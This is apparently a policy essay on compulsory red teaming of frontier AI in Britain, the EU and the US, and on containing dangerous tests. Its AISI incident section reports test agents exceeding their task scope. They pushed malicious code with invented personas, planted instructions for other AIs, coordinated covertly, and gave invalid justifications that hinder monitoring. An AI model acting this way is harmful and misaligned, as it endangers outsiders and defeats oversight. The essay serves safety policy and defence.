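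The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot or prevent harm. The same reasoning supports requiring the developer of the network-intrusion model to test it. A hospital that buys the model can't examine its training or hire a team to attack its filters for a month.

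Voluntary access also has a mixed record. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been unable to test some developers' models before release. So when Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 two years later, it was not the first such gap, even if it was the first for that company.

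#### Developers who want to be regulated

Some of the strongest support for compulsion now comes from companies that would have to comply. On the day it lost Fable 5, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the model returned, Anthropic called for strong regulation applied equally to all frontier developers. It had good reason to prefer a written rule after spending 18 days under an improvised order.

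Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further on testing and calls for a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release. For other models, Microsoft would rely more on evaluation by the developer and independent assessors, with outside scrutiny increasing with the risk. It argues that the most advanced models may have abilities nobody has seen before, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that outsiders lack.

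Microsoft also wants legislation that gives governments a range of responses in advance. They could start by demanding more information or testing, then require better safeguards, monitoring or conditions on release. In severe cases they could restrict a developer's access to computing power or permit stronger public control. Having a range of responses would suit red teaming, because results are rarely a simple pass or fail. If the network-intrusion model's filters held against novices but not against an organised gang, the government could allow sales to verified businesses and delay general access until a retest.

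Microsoft already tests voluntarily with both CAISI and AISI, so its proposal would benefit it by binding competitors that have made no such agreement. That doesn't make the argument wrong, because careful developers can lose sales to hasty ones.

### What Britain has promised and proposed

Keir Starmer's government promised binding requirements in 2024 but never passed a law to impose them. His successor, Andy Burnham, has spoken more urgently about the risk, while his ministers have sent different signals about legislation.

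In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October he was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer told Breese that this was an overstatement, because a developer can train on material it owns or has licensed. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not address testing, because British customers mostly use models trained abroad.

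#### The October clause

In mid-October the government nevertheless tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could apply to foreign developers. Ministers had earlier widened the bill to cover data centres. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and sanction them if they refused.

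The clause would therefore create the first two of the three powers. The sanctions Smith describes would punish a refusal to cooperate but would not block a model for doing badly in a test.

The clause would apply to a developer through its customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, or built something on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier. This sensibly focuses on the places where a failure would do the most harm, but the clause may apply too late to require a test before the first release. If the developer of the network-intrusion model released it in May and a British electricity company adopted it in August, the clause might not apply until August. Ministers could then demand tests of the current version and its successors.

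Compulsory testing would also be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for free. The developer might have no staff, assets or revenue in Britain, and an electricity company could be running the model without having told the developer.

Smith objected that the government had introduced such broad powers at the last stage for substantial amendments, and expected 26 October to be the only real chance for debate. The committee had already said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess the protections proposed in the bill. Its November report still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as a gap, so the clause had evidently not settled the question for the committee.

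#### Principles without a duty

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AISI had written to him. The institute was highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham proposed four principles for international discussion: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of developers' risk management, and the use of AI for good.

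Of Burnham's principles, independent verification is the closest to compulsory red teaming. He suggested that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which would give them far more time and access than a visit before launch. A resident tester could watch the network-intrusion model improve over months and attack early versions of its filters. But the tester could grow too close to the company, so it would help to rotate the experts and pay them with public money. Burnham presented his principles as the start of a conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, and did not commit to making them law.

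Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). The report came shortly after Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm. The two positions are compatible, because testing can be normal without being compulsory, but the company that most wants to launch early is the least likely to follow a norm.

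### The objections to compulsion

#### Losing access to new models

Reynolds's main worry is that a British law would lead developers to keep their newest models out of the country. He told the BBC that the UK would have "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also said that no country could pass such a law alone. Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, writes that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems.

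If compulsory testing led developers to withhold new models from Britain, British companies would have to defend themselves with older models while attackers abroad used newer ones. AISI would also have fewer models to test and would know less about the threats it is supposed to study.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7 per cent of model releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. These figures support Reynolds less than they seem to. The UK had no law on testing frontier models, so something else must have caused the delays there. If the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference between the two rates, it would have affected four more releases in every hundred, but the EU's many other digital rules probably explain some of that difference. But an average over all releases could hide a much larger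 effect on the few models that matter most for security, and developers would lose less by withholding a model from Britain than from the EU because the British market is smaller.

Keeping testing voluntary doesn't guarantee access to models either, as Britain learned with Mythos 5.1. It may still be the better choice, as Reynolds thinks, if American officials would treat a British law requiring tests as a provocation.

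Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A law could do this and still limit the risk that worries Reynolds if it required developers to show evidence of testing when they start selling in the UK, and accepted the Model Report they have already written for the EU. Microsoft recommends this kind of recognition where two countries' requirements and methods are equivalent. The developer of the network-intrusion model would then have little extra work, and few developers would give up a market to avoid sending a document they already have. Requiring developers to give AISI the model itself before launch would be more demanding, and they would be more likely to refuse.

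#### Rules against discretion

The White House objects that strict regulation would slow American companies without making anyone safer. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Rules can indeed fail to reduce risk. For example, a law requiring 1,000 hours of jailbreak testing would not have stopped an agent that attacked a third party during training.

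Discretion also has practical advantages. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic three days after the launch, and the department could draw on intelligence that could not be included in a public rule. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the early reports implied, three days would have seemed a fast response. A regulator that had to publish its evidence and hear objections first might not have acted before criminals started using the model.

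The Fable 5 case nonetheless weakens the argument that leaving developers unregulated protects innovation. The company lost its best product with about 90 minutes' notice and had to guess the reason. No provision of the EU's AI Act has yet had a comparable effect on a frontier model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. In June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) had published a congressional letter raising similar questions about what the order meant for other developers.

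Mayer Brown suggests a compromise within export law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, the department could place models with those features in a holding category of its public control list, so that every developer could see the threshold. Export law would still be an awkward tool, because it concerns foreigners' access and an American criminal can misuse a jailbreak just as easily.

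#### Rules written by the companies they cover

Companies that ask for regulation may also benefit from it. If a compulsory assessment costs £5 million, a developer with £10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the assessment, while one with £20 million would spend a quarter. The larger developer could publicly support the rule as a safety measure while the cost kept smaller competitors out. When an industry shapes its regulator's decisions to suit itself, economists call it regulatory capture.

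A rule limited to the most capable models largely spares small companies the burden, since few of them can afford to train one. Microsoft's proposal and the EU's threshold are meant to work this way. The greater danger is that companies could shape the standards in their own favour. Microsoft wants governments to build on practices developed by the industry, though it says they should keep authority over the requirements. Anthropic and its partners are drafting the scale for judging jailbreaks of their own products. They know the subject best and should contribute, but a company could easily, even unintentionally, favour a definition that classed an embarrassing jailbreak of its own model as minor. AISI or another public body should test the scale on real jailbreaks from several developers before any government relies on it.

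### What a power to stop a release would need

A duty to test is the easiest of the three powers to defend, since any careful developer would do most of the testing anyway. There is a good case for compulsory government access to the few models at the frontier, and Reynolds's worry is the main reason for a medium-sized country to act alongside others. The power to block a release is harder to defend, because wrongly blocking a model or wrongly allowing its release can do great harm.

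Officials would need to know roughly how much delaying a release would lower the chance of a serious attack. Suppose a 30-day delay to the network-intrusion model would cost its developer and customers £100 million, and a successful attack on a hospital network would do £5 billion of damage. The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 2 percentage points (£100 million ÷ £5 billion). If a red team reports only "we found a jailbreak", officials can't tell whether the reduction would be 0.02 or 20 percentage points. They could make a rough estimate if the red team also reported which attackers could use the jailbreak, for how long, and what they would gain over existing tools.

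The law would therefore have to define a failure in advance. For this model, ministers might set the limit at a jailbreak that lets a novice with $30,000 complete an intrusion that no freely available model could help with. The developer would know what to test for, and AISI could repeat the attack. A narrow jailbreak that only gets the model to find known flaws in a piece of code would fall well short of the limit. As open models improved, they could help with more intrusions, so the limit would rise without a new law.

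Officials would also need a way to act in an emergency and correct mistakes soon afterwards. They could impose a short suspension immediately, give the developer their reasons within a day or two, and get an independent technical review within perhaps two weeks. If the reviewers found that weaker models could do the same thing, the suspension would lapse. This procedure could have returned Fable 5 several days earlier, and it would have provided an assessment of the jailbreak's seriousness from someone other than Anthropic.

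How early the government must act depends on whether a model is closed or has open weights. Fable 5 was withdrawn worldwide within hours of one letter, so for a closed model, a power to suspend access after launch is nearly as good as a power to block the launch, apart from the damage done in between. This favours letting closed models go on sale without prior approval, provided the government has tested them and can act quickly on what it learns later. The same letter would have achieved almost nothing three days after an open-weight launch. If governments are to have a power to block any release in advance, they need it most for open-weight models.

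## Keeping tests of dangerous models from causing harm

If governments require more testing, they also need to make sure the tests are safe. A hacking test combines a capable model with attack tools and weakened safeguards, so the agent could get into a real company's network and cause the harm the testers were trying to prevent.

The obvious precaution is a sandbox, a closed computer environment that keeps the agent away from other systems. A criminal using the network-intrusion model would let it download tools, look up flaws in the victim's software and write to the victim's employees. An agent in a sandbox can do none of this, so it may fail at a task it could complete for a criminal. If it succeeds, the test still proves that the model can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains.

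Testers who open the connection get a more realistic result, but they put outsiders at risk who never agreed to take part.

### What happened at AISI in July 2026

On 4 August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts. In each attempt, an agent had to work alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network.

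AISI kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its other systems. It gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' hacking filters. Both choices were common practice. AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models already trained to behave well.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the simulated network.

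| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. It also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The runs were therefore not independent, so the figure of nine out of 43 may overstate how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fresh test.

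On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The testers began checking within minutes and found the attack on the open-source project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left and warn the users it had contacted.

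AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but this was partly because outsiders were alert. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

### Why the agents did it

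A faulty prompt in the test partly explains the agent's unsanctioned actions. In a number of runs, it led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the task's intended scope. An agent that keeps looking for a solution after that is more likely to try something forbidden. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

A follow-up study on 23 October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), looked for causes in the model. The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation, studied what Mythos 5 did and wrote there, and asked it about the limits of its task. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but the reasons it gave did not support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that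 an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

These results are evidence against the most charitable explanation, that the agent mistook real people for part of an exercise. If that were the only cause, the attacks should have mostly stopped in cases where the model could give the right answer when asked directly. Still, the agent may not have used that knowledge halfway through a long task.

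Testers can't rely on the model's own explanation in either case. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Developers need to know which explanation is right, because an improvement that depends on recognising a test could disappear in real use.

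### Similar incidents at developers

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet during tests built by an outside evaluation partner. Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, although its instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access.

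Meta and OpenAI had similar problems. Sibenco reports that the Anthropic incidents, one at Meta and the second of two at OpenAI all arose in test environments run by Irregular, the testing company that also works with AISI. When several developers use the same testing company, one weak set-up can expose outsiders to all of their models. Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* quotes OpenAI's statement that what its agent set up in the second incident "did not work", and that Irregular had since added safeguards. OpenAI's first incident was the attack on Hugging Face, after which it announced stronger safeguards for its most advanced models (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

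Incidents during testing can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found nothing else as serious.

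*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said detection after an incident "will not be enough". An apology months after an attack does little to protect the organisation that was attacked.

### What AISI changed, and what it had left to do

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised not to resume them until it had made three changes.

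- **Internet access.** Testers must now justify access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI has also added finer network controls to its cyber ranges, which it was already using in all its other evaluations.
- **Monitoring.** A system built for the purpose watches each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design.** Designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could reach. They also check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

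On 1 October the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had made these changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most of its evaluations. It called the work a first phase, so some tests were still on hold. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and to arrange an independent review by METR, though the two were still working out the review's scope. The review matters because AISI had run the test, investigated the incident and judged its own fixes.

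The order of the changes makes sense, because monitoring alone would leave too much risk. Testers need 149 attempts at a task to rule out a 2 per cent success rate. If an agent acted against outsiders as often as Mythos 5 did in July, about 31 of those attempts would involve unsanctioned actions (149 × 9/43). A monitor that stopped 95 per cent of them in time would still let one or two through. Network controls that prevent the agent from reaching outsiders would remove most of the danger before the monitor had to act.

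Monitoring is also the least mature of the three. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with the models.

### Does any government require containment?

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to keep dangerous tests from causing harm. Its Code of Practice gives signatories duties during development that can cover an unsafe test, and the AI Office has asked developers about containment. But neither those duties nor those questions specify which controls would be enough, and lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act applies to testing before release.

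Stanciuc noted that the White House finished its testing framework weeks after agents had breached companies. Outsiders haven't seen the text, so they can't tell whether it specifies how the agencies must contain the models they receive. Some related advice is public. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, a page from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, lists CISA, the NSA and the British NCSC as co-authors of guidance on securing AI agents. That guidance is for organisations that adopt agents, however, and a hacking test with the safeguards off needs stricter precautions than ordinary office use.

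The UK has no binding rule, only the voluntary best practice that the AI Security Institute is helping to develop.

The most directly relevant guidance comes from Australia, which is outside the three systems but belongs to the International Network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026) covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which testers have reduced the safeguards. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, use credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards, so an instruction to leave outsiders alone would have been worth adding to AISI's test but not sufficient on its own.

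The Australian text is only guidance. The case for making containment compulsory is stronger than for most other parts of red teaming, because the people at risk have no contract with the tester and no way to refuse. A rule that listed a few required outcomes, such as no uncontrolled route to outside systems and a tested way to stop every run, would go out of date more slowly than one that listed products or settings. The rule should also cover government testers, because one that covered only developers would not have applied to the July incident.

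### What containment costs

Stricter containment can make a test less informative, but how much depends on what the test is meant to measure. The table shows where each of AISI's changes could reduce realism and how testers might make up for it.

| Change | What the test may lose | What could offset the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internet access | Tools and information that an attacker could download | Local copies of tools and reference material, with a short list of approved sites |
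| Monitoring that can stop a run | Attempts that a false alarm cuts short | Reporting stopped runs separately instead of counting them as failures |
| Limits on what an agent can reach | Contact with real people and networks | Imitation companies and employees, or real targets whose owners have agreed |

An imitation network already contains the machines that the agent has to attack, so a test using local copies of the tools should give mostly the same result. Such a test reveals less about whether an agent can deceive busy employees or adapt to an unfamiliar company. To study those abilities, testers can have the agent attack a real network with the owner's permission, as firms do in ordinary security testing.

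Some of the changes should also make tests more accurate. Models have searched the internet for solutions to AISI's challenges, and blocking internet access prevents this cheating. Checking that a task is solvable also helps, because a model's failure at an impossible task does not measure its skill.

Simulations can also reveal bad behaviour. The October study reproduced the attacks without a real target, and AISI's September finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks came from simulations too. But a model's good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one.

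Testers could measure how much containment reduces a model's performance by giving it the same tasks with and without internet access. If it succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts without access and 26 per cent with it, they would need roughly 400 attempts under each condition to distinguish that difference from chance. Making 400 connected attempts with the newest model would recreate the danger that containment is meant to prevent, so testers should start with an older, weaker model and a filtered connection. The result would only approximate the effect on a stronger model, which may make better use of the internet.

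Containment also has to improve as models do. AISI judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In March 2026 it had published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. Before each major hacking test, testers could run it on the new model, with a second, stronger sandbox around the first. If the model broke out of the first sandbox, they would know to postpone the hacking test until they had repaired that sandbox.
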